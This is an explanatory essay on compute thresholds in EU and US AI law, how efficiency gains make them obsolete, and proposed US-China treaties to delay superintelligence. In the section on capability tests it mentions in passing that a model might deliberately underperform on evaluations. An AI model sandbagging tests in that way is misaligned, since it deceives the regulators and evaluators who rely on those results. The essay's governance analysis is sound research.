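The European Union and several US states use the amount of compute in a training run to decide which developers have extra safety duties. A developer whose model passes the threshold mainly has to report on it, assess its risks and, in the EU, protect it from theft, but none of these laws bans training. If the threshold is in the wrong place, developers either do this work for harmless models or skip it for dangerous ones.

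### The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", and regulators presume that it does if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

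According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

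A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer must provide the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't use its safeguards to claim an exemption, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none.

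The guidelines also tell developers to count pre-training, later training and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including examples they discard. Developers leave out exploratory research and, in distillation, the training of the teacher model. Distilling BERT into DistilBERT took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. If a developer could distil a 10^26 FLOP model at the same ratio, the student would need only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and would stay below the threshold. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so training with 8-bit numbers saves money but doesn't reduce the compute counted.

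Mixture-of-experts models need less training compute than dense models of the same size. DeepSeek's V3 used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. A dense model with as many parameters, trained on the same amount of text, would have used about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

The Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error of up to 30%. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a 30% error equals about three months of progress, so an outdated threshold matters much more than an imprecise estimate.

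Lawmakers expected the Act's compute threshold to become outdated. In Recital 111 of the preamble, they call it an "initial threshold" that should change as algorithms and hardware improve. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend it when necessary, which it can do through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

The Commission has been slow to use this power. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. An internal note made the review a priority for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In May 2026, the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page still described the threshold as "currently under review", and in late November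 the Article 51 page still gave 10^25. In the 16 months after July 2025, a threefold yearly efficiency gain would have cut the compute needed for a fixed capability by a factor of 4.3, and fivefold yearly growth would have made the largest training runs 8.5 times larger.

### The US threshold of 10^26 operations

The US figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler (2024) noted in *Training Compute Thresholds* that no developer had officially reported such a model by July 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, uses the same figure.

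SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Every developer of a model above this threshold must publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of their affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions so that they still apply to developers at the frontier. Only the legislature can change them.

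New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 combined the 10^26 threshold with a minimum compute cost of $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute, which would have closed part of the gap in EU law. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law and added a revenue condition of $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 also has a revenue condition.

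### The same capability three years later

EU negotiators agreed on their figure in December 2023, two months after Biden signed his order, so both thresholds are now about three years old. If efficiency improves by a factor r each year, then after t years a developer can match a model at the original threshold with

compute needed = original threshold / r^t

The table gives the result after three years.

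| Efficiency gain per year | Compute to match a 10^25 FLOP model | Compute to match a 10^26 FLOP model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10× | 10^22 | 10^23 |

At the threefold rate, a developer could now match the capability that the US threshold originally represented while staying well below the EU threshold. At the tenfold rate, matching a 10^25 FLOP model from 2023 would take only 10^22 FLOP. That is a tenth of the training compute a model must normally exceed for the Commission to treat it as general-purpose.

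All three rates are uncertain for this purpose because the first two leave out post-training and the third is Ho's personal estimate. The last row is the least certain because some gains may appear only in large training runs, and a run of 10^22 FLOP would not benefit from them.

Some models now match or exceed GPT-4's capability with training compute below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Outside estimates put GPT-4 itself above that threshold. DeepSeek-V3 reached similar capability 21 months later with less than 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The later DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp also used less than 4 × 10^24 FLOP and scored far higher than GPT-4 on the Artificial Analysis index. The EU's presumption of systemic risk applies to neither DeepSeek model, although the Commission could still designate them.

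Regulators could measure the drift by comparing recent small models with a 2023 model near the threshold. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines lists a language model with 1.7 billion parameters and 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, the same compute as in the middle row of the table. If new models trained with that much compute still perform much worse than the leading models of 2023, the threefold rate is too fast for this purpose.

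### Whether to lower or raise the threshold

The right correction depends on the purpose of the rule. To cover every model with the capabilities of a 10^25 FLOP model from 2023, the Commission has to lower the threshold as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples each year, the threshold after three years would be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. To cover only the few most advanced models, it has to raise the threshold as training runs grow. At Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year, the threshold after three years would be 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 3,375, which is the growth in effective compute over that period.

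A regulator needs an efficiency estimate only for the first purpose. When better methods reach all leading developers, every model improves but the same developers stay ahead, so a rule about the most advanced models can use compute alone. The efficiency rate matters for that rule too if some developers have much better methods than others, because a model trained with less compute can then be among the best.

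In its guidelines, the European Commission treats the threshold as a way to identify the most advanced models at any given time. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission expects this level to change. Heim and Koessler read the Act the same way. On this reading, the threshold of 10^25 FLOP is now too low.

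This is hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon doesn't become safer because another company has released a better one. Heim and Koessler reply that society can adapt, for example by improving its defences, so the same capability may become less dangerous over time. They therefore treat the efficiency rate as the fastest pace at which regulators might need to lower a threshold. Adaptation is less likely to help against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, for the reasons Pilz and colleagues gave.

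The Act also mentions "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason to change the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper chips let more developers afford a 10^25 FLOP model but don't make the model more capable. The larger number of developers may be a reason to raise the threshold if the regulator can't supervise them all.

### The cost of setting it too low or too high

Over time, a fixed training-compute threshold covers more models that are no longer near the frontier, while models just below it become more capable.

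The growing number of models above 10^25 FLOP illustrates the first problem. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, that its developer had officially reported to be above the threshold. Outside estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above it, and Heim and Koessler thought there might be a handful more. By April 2026, Bertuzzi was reporting in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) relays a count of more than 30, but the same website had given 12 a month earlier, so the exact number is doubtful.

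Each additional model above the threshold requires more evaluations, security measures and reports, and more work for the officials who check them. These costs are small for OpenAI or Google but may not be for a young company. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute for a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million. If the number of operations per dollar has since grown by a factor of 1.5 each year, the same run now costs less than $3 million. Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies.

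If the threshold is too high, the regulator may never hear about a dangerous model. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but it first has to find out what they can do. A developer above the threshold has already notified the Commission and has a strong incentive to explain why its model is harmless. An unnecessary notification is therefore easier to correct than a missing one, which favours a low threshold as long as the first duties cost little. Evaluations and strong security are expensive, so the decision to require them should rest on a better test than training compute.

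Lowering the threshold each year also stops working eventually. At the prices above, a run of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP costs about $100,000, and one of 10^22 costs less than $3,000. No regulator could supervise everyone able to spend that much. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a compute threshold can contain a particular capability for only a short time.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), accept that training compute is a crude guide to risk. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting text, better prediction usually makes it more capable, and more capable models are usually more dangerous, but each relationship is only approximate. They defend thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to examine. In their view, evaluations and risk assessments should then determine which safeguards a developer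 needs, and developers should be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary.

The main argument for compute thresholds is that they are practical. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. Cloud providers can check the figure without seeing the developer's methods. Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares most small companies and universities. Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The EU, for instance, applies stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, without first proving that a particular platform is harmful.

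Sara Hooker's 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* questions whether compute tracks risk well enough and warns that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the limited role they give to thresholds. They expect the relationship between compute and capability to change gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

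Hooker's warning about obsolescence has held up well. Even at the threefold rate, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 27-fold in three years, and the Commission hasn't changed its threshold in that time. But this is a stronger reason to update a threshold than to abolish it. Compute is still useful for a rule about the most advanced models because the leading developers still train their best models with far more of it than most others can afford.

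Her doubt about risk is harder to answer for specialised models. Biden's order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this threshold made sense, because data quality matters more for such models and specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. A threshold low enough to catch the dangerous models might cover many research groups.

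Heim and Koessler also argue that developers can't easily evade a compute threshold, because training with less compute and the same methods produces a weaker model. Distillation weakens this argument because it is a different method, and the EU doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher model. A company with a large model could sell a distilled version that stays below the threshold, and so could other companies with access to a strong model's outputs.

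### Compute spent after training

Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting models use more compute when they answer. Each causes a different problem for the law.

The EU and California both count post-training compute toward the total. Heim and Koessler had advised counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the general-purpose models that they knew of. Developers have since moved much more compute into reinforcement learning, so the broader legal definitions have proved the better choice. The total still understates the effect of post-training, because a small amount can greatly improve a model. Heim and Koessler cite gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute.

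One proposal is to set the threshold about ten times lower to leave room for future improvements of this kind. That margin would cover gains of up to tenfold, but not the largest gains cited for such improvements. It would last only 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year, and one year if efficiency increases tenfold each year.

Compute used to answer users' questions doesn't count toward the thresholds. A model that is below the frontier when it answers immediately can be close to it when it works on a problem for hours. Developers can partly substitute this compute for training compute, so they could stay below a threshold by training a smaller model and using more compute on each answer.

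This would be expensive for a company with millions of users, so a training threshold still works fairly well for widely used products. It works less well for rare but dangerous tasks, where someone may need only a few good answers. It makes more sense to evaluate models with as much inference compute as a determined attacker could afford than to add all users' compute to the legal total, which would then rise with a model's popularity even if its abilities stayed the same.

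### Scheduled updates

The EU and California both use a fixed compute threshold that officials review. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that the US government consider changing its threshold at least every couple of months, and more often if progress sped up. The Commission's review shows that practice can fall far short of that recommendation.

Lawmakers could instead write a schedule for lowering the threshold into the law. To keep the threshold tied to a fixed capability, the schedule must assume a rate of efficiency improvement, and if that rate is wrong, the error grows every year. Suppose the law lowers the threshold threefold a year. If the true rate is tenfold, the threshold is 37 times too high after three years. If the true rate is 2.1-fold, it is about three times too low. Officials would have to check the schedule against tests of real models, as in the comparison with small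 models described above.

A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models can be updated without an efficiency rate. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that always stays ten times below the largest training run. Grok 4 is the largest known run, so under this rule the EU threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This is safer than following a projected growth rate, since the fivefold trend gives a threshold of 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, more compute than any known model has used.

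If a threshold were tied to the largest training run, one unusually large run would raise it and release most other developers from their duties. A regulator could avoid this by using, for example, the tenth-largest run. The Commission already has much of the information it would need, because developers must report their compute to two significant figures when they notify it of a model. It would need other ways to find models whose developers don't operate in the EU.

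### Capability tests and effective compute

A capability test would solve the drift problem, because the same score would trigger the same duties however little compute a model used. The AI Act already allows the Commission to use benchmarks. However, according to the internal note reported by LexisNexis, work on the criteria for systemic risk was a low priority in 2026, so compute will probably remain the main test for some time.

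Heim and Koessler think capability tests are too difficult to use as the first filter. Small changes in a question's wording can change the result, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Developers can also train a model to do badly on a known test, and a model might deliberately underperform. Above all, the results come too late to protect a model during training.

These objections are weaker against a cheap test that supplements the compute threshold. The Commission could ask the developer of every model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP for the model's scores on a few standard benchmarks, then examine any model that does unusually well for its size. A dishonest developer could still hide its model's abilities, but V3 and many other models with low training compute have open weights, so the Commission could test them itself.

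Effective compute looks like a compromise between the two methods, since it adjusts training compute for better algorithms. Heim and Koessler advise against using it in regulation because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure it. The rate of efficiency improvement, for example, is disputed. Relative to 2023 methods, V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would count as about 6 × 10^24 if efficiency improved 1.8-fold in the year before its release, and as 3.3 × 10^25 if it improved tenfold. The first figure is below the EU threshold and the second is above it, so developers would have a strong reason to argue for the lowest rate.

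### Company-level criteria

Revenue conditions like California's are easy to check and don't depend on how fast training efficiency improves. They also limit the most expensive duties to companies that can afford them. The EU has no such condition for systemic risk, so a small company whose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute has the same basic duties as a large one.

In California, high revenue only adds duties for developers that have already passed 10^26 operations, so it does not affect a rich company whose capable model stays below that number. A lawmaker who wanted to reduce the effect of drift could let either condition trigger an examination, for instance by covering any company that spends a large amount on AI development, whatever the size of its individual models. This would also remove the incentive to stay just below a compute threshold and cover models that a large developer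 distils from its own.

It wouldn't help with small companies or with anonymous developers who modify an open-weight model. According to the European Commission, someone who modifies another developer's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what DeepSeek used to train V3. Most people who adapt a powerful model will use far less, so the law relies on the original developer to anticipate what they might do with it.

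## Two proposals for international restraint

The EU and US laws let a developer that meets its duties train a model of any size. Two groups of researchers want governments to go much further and delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. In 2025, researchers at MIRI proposed that the United States and China ban large training runs worldwide and restrict research that makes training more efficient. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that the two countries let training runs keep growing under inspection while slowing improvements in algorithms.

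### The MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a complete draft treaty with commentary. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above that ceiling. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the training site, who would check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. People could keep using models that predate the agreement but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

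The drafters set the ceiling slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. They expected models of that size to be harmless with 2025 algorithms, and they wanted to leave some room for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 used 3.3 times as much compute as the ceiling allows, so if efficiency triples each year, a developer could match it under the ceiling after about 13 months, a period that has already passed. But V3 was not dangerous, and nobody knows the more important figure, which is how far the ceiling is from the first dangerous model.

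To enforce the ceiling, governments would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The drafters estimate that a cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

The drafters expected these thresholds to need revision. The head of the agreement's technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This procedure is much faster than the European Commission's review. Officials would also test models trained between the two thresholds, which would show them how fast efficiency was improving.

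### Why the agreement restricts research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They propose it anyway, mainly because the compute needed for a given capability is estimated to fall threefold a year. At that rate, inspectors would have to find clusters a third as large each year, until ordinary consumer computers were powerful enough to be dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps, and officials might get little warning of the next one. The 2024 study behind the threefold estimate credited the Transformer with a 7.2-fold reduction in compute, equal to about 1.8 years of progress at that rate. Scher and colleagues also worry that an approach other than deep learning, the method behind today's models, could succeed with far less compute.

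They would therefore ban or supervise research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across small clusters, and on more efficient chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that probably only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development.

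How urgent these limits are depends on the efficiency rate. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 1,000 times more compute than the ceiling allows. That would be 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, twice the total for Grok 4. If efficiency improves by a factor r each year, a developer can reach the capability without breaking the ceiling after

years = ln 1,000 / ln r

The table also shows when someone could do it with a year-long run on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that inspectors would not monitor. Such a cluster performs about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year.

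| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | Years until a run at the ceiling is enough | Years until 16 unmonitored chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60× | Highest catch-up estimate | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 10× | Ho's judgement, all of training | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 3× | Pre-training up to 2023 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| 2.1× | Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| 1.57× | Patel and Han, with compute held fixed | 15 | 17 |
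| 1.3× | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | 26 | 29 |

The last two columns are close together because a small cluster can perform half the ceiling's compute in a year, so lowering the ceiling gains little time. At the threefold rate, a violator would no longer need a monitored cluster less than eight months after the original ceiling stopped working. Governments would also have to lower the limit on cluster size, and Scher and colleagues think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find.

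The margin of 1,000 is only an example. Each tenfold increase or decrease in it changes the result by 2.1 years at the threefold rate and by seven months at the 60-fold rate.

A month later, Aaron Scher, one of the drafters, proposed a 20-fold yearly rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. At that rate, the gap would close in 2.3 years. But this is a rate of catch-up progress, and the faster rates apply if someone has already trained a dangerous model, because others can then copy its recipe or distil it. If governments act before anyone has trained one, the slower rates in the table are a better guide.

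The drafters want the halt to last until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades. To keep a 1,000-fold gap open for 20 years, governments would have to hold efficiency gains below 1.41-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, research limits would have to remove 69% of progress if efficiency would otherwise improve threefold a year, 85% if it would improve tenfold, and 92% if it would improve 60-fold. If efficiency would improve only 1.3-fold a year without research limits, the ceiling would last 20 years without them.

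### How efficiency gains undermine enforcement

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett, another of the agreement's drafters, examines how governments could lose the ability to enforce such a regime. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, but thinks governments could recover untracked chips with difficulty. He concludes that governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

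That seems too pessimistic unless the ceiling is just below the dangerous level. Even if efficiency improves 60-fold a year, a 1,000-fold margin lasts 20 months, and at threefold a year a margin of only ten lasts about two years. His conclusion is more convincing if several problems arise together. For example, developers are learning to train one model across many separate clusters. If the slow connections between clusters did not reduce performance, 100 hidden clusters of 16 H100s could perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, 50 times the ceiling. That hundredfold increase over a single hidden cluster is equivalent to more than four years of efficiency gains at the threefold rate.

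Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted cluster size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each measure makes enforcement more intrusive, and a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

A training ceiling also has to take effect before anyone trains a dangerous model. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but they can run it on a few. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor what people run as well as what they train. They would still have to do this if the developer deleted the model, since the developer could not prove to a rival country that no copies remained.

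### The AI 2040 plan

The AI Futures Project published its proposal as a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In its *AI 2040* announcement, the group calls the scenario a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

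In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, summarises the plan's main terms. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, both countries declare their compute and let inspectors count chips, and developers train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent.

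Until the pause, training runs would keep growing. Forethought reports that the plan takes them from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035, 100 million times MIRI's ceiling. They would grow about 4.6-fold a year over those nine years, close to the recent trend, so any slowdown relative to that trend would have to come almost entirely from software.

The plan restricts software instead of compute partly for practical reasons. Inspectors can count chips, but algorithms are information and spread easily. The plan is therefore for most improvement to come from larger training runs, whose size governments can see and control. Companies that must publish their research also have less reason to race for a better algorithm, since they can't keep the profit to themselves. And a secret project with 100,000 chips, which could be decisive in a world that had dismantled its chip industry, gains little advantage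 if the legal projects have a great deal of compute.

However, publishing research would give a secret project every new method without the work of developing it. That raises the catch-up rate even if frontier progress slows.

Slowing software progress is more valuable when efficiency is improving faster. If efficiency would otherwise improve threefold a year, nine years of progress would multiply effective compute by about 20,000, on top of the millionfold growth in training compute. At tenfold a year, the factor would be a billion. Stopping all software progress would reduce the growth of effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, by 42% in the first case and 60% in the second. But governments would have to suppress better algorithms while developers trained ever larger models, and there is evidence that this would be hard.

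### What scale-dependent gains imply for both proposals

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that most efficiency gains depend on scale. Forethought argues that, if this is so, a ceiling on training compute would work better on its own than MIRI's drafters assumed, while limits on research would work less well if compute kept growing.

For example, suppose researchers find a new method that is twice as efficient as today's at 10^26 FLOP, and its advantage grows with compute as quickly as the Transformer's advantage over older networks did. At 10^32 FLOP, the new method would be about 400 times as efficient as today's. At MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, it would be only a third as efficient, so a developer who obeyed the ceiling would have no reason to use it.

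Larger runs also make such methods easier to notice, so under the AI 2040 plan governments would be trying to suppress discoveries that become more valuable and more obvious every year. Forethought considers this moderate evidence against limiting algorithms without limiting compute. The argument relies partly on Forethought's untested belief that post-training gains also depend on scale.

Inspectors could make suppression easier than Forethought suggests. If large runs may take place only in audited clusters, inspectors could block unapproved methods there, as under MIRI's list of approved techniques. Researchers could still discover such methods in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage in models trained with less than 10^17 FLOP, which a handful of chips can perform in minutes.

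Barnett's earlier work also suggests that researchers can find many useful methods with little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), he catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute their developers had needed. About half would still have been possible under a cap set at the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s. He concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

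Barnett's finding is compatible with Forethought's, despite the apparent contradiction, because Barnett estimated how much compute it takes to discover a method, while Forethought's argument depends on how much compute the method saves afterwards. Researchers under a ceiling could discover a method on eight chips and gain almost nothing from it until someone trained a much larger model. A ceiling could therefore hold capabilities down for years while useful methods accumulated. If the agreement then collapsed, the first large training run could use all of them. MIRI's research limits would help to prevent this, even if the ceiling alone worked well while everyone obeyed it.

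Without limits on research, how long the ceiling would last depends on how fast efficiency improves at fixed compute. At the 13% a year implied by the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues measured, a 1,000-fold gap would take 57 years to close, compared with 15 years at Patel and Han's rate. Some participants in the debate about AI 2040 prefer a version of the plan that restricts the supply of chips but lets algorithms improve, and one of them guessed that it could gain 15 to 30 years. For a 1,000-fold gap to last that long, efficiency would have to improve between 1.26-fold and 1.58-fold a year, which is possible only if most past gains depended on scale.

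Forethought is therefore right that the threefold rate makes research limits seem more necessary than they are. But governments may still need them, because several kinds of progress may not require larger training runs.

### Distillation, data and AI researchers

MIRI's agreement would leave the existing large models in use. Distilling one of them could put its abilities into a model that fits under the ceiling and perhaps runs on a few unmonitored chips. But a student model doesn't normally exceed its teacher, and the best available teacher would stop improving under a ceiling. Distillation could spread the capabilities of 2026 much more widely but would not by itself create dangerous new ones.

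Distillation is a bigger problem for the AI 2040 plan, in which the best models improve until 2035. If outsiders could use models at the level of top human experts, they could collect training data from them. Distilling a model trained with 10^32 FLOP would take 3 × 10^30 FLOP at DistilBERT's ratio of 3%, which is too much for a small group. But a small group may need only one of the model's abilities, and could settle for a much weaker version of it. The plan would need limits on who may use the best models and for what.

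Better data can also improve models without larger training runs. Patel and Han measured gains from better data that, if they continued, would alone close a 1,000-fold gap in about 17 years.

Governments would find data work hard to restrict. Scher and colleagues include data curation and generation among the methods they want to control, and developers would have to show inspectors all the data for any run above 10^22 FLOP. But the proposed agreement would also encourage research on medicine, materials and other applications. A company that pays doctors to write thousands of worked diagnoses would be doing permitted research, yet those diagnoses might also improve a general-purpose model's reasoning. It is much harder for inspectors to judge how a dataset would affect a model than to check an algorithm against an approved list.

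The counterargument that has gained the most force since 2025 is that AI systems could do the research themselves. MIRI's proposal would restrict a few thousand people. It would let existing models keep running because, as of August 2025, they didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is now speeding up AI research. If AI assistance doubled the pace of efficiency progress, from threefold to ninefold a year, a 1,000-fold gap would close in 3.1 years instead of 6.3.

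An agreement signed today would therefore probably have to limit what people may do with existing models, which the drafters expected to be much harder than limiting training. A Forethought report warns that if AI research sped up its own progress without more hardware, rules based on compute would quickly become outdated for the leading developers. The AI 2040 plan is more exposed to this danger because by 2035 it would allow AI systems as good as the best human researchers to run on enormous amounts of compute.

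A completely new approach to AI could undermine both proposals. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden improvements that work with far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare, and that AI 2040 gives no special reason to expect more of them. That is a fair reason to think the risk is small in any one year, but a decades-long halt would give researchers much more time to find such an approach.

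### Compute growth and the time to respond

Under either proposal, each country must be able to react if the other secretly breaks the agreement. Gan models how much time a country would have to react. In his example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from methods that spread from the leader. The follower gains less from these methods as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

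The follower needs less time to catch up if both countries keep adding chips during the pause, because a secret project can then use more compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so two years into the pause the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasts, the more each country must spend on monitoring to deter cheating, until monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Cooperation can last 25.5 months if both countries commit to verified safety research, and 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. The AI 2040 plan calls for a pause of 60 months.

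Gan describes these numbers as illustrative, and they depend on assumptions about what each country gains from cooperating. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates. The AI 2040 plan would permit the same growth rate as Gan's. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a limit of fourfold annual growth on the production of chips and robots, which is a doubling every six months. In 2032, the United States alone could have chips equivalent to 5 billion H100s. If it hid 0.1% of them, they could perform more than 10^29 FLOP in a year, about 300 times the compute used for Grok 4.

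More compute would also make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. According to a calculation in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a post about the plan, AI research would accelerate 25 times faster if the deal broke down in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. A commenter replies that some experiments take a week no matter how many chips researchers have. The true speed-up would probably be far below 600, but it would still be larger after years of growth in compute.

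MIRI's proposed agreement would let the United States and China limit chip production. That would slow or stop this effect but not remove it, because better algorithms have the same effect as more chips. If efficiency improved threefold a year during a five-year halt, a secret project would need about 1/240 of the original compute to reach the same capability by the end. If it improved 1.3-fold a year, the project would still need more than a quarter.
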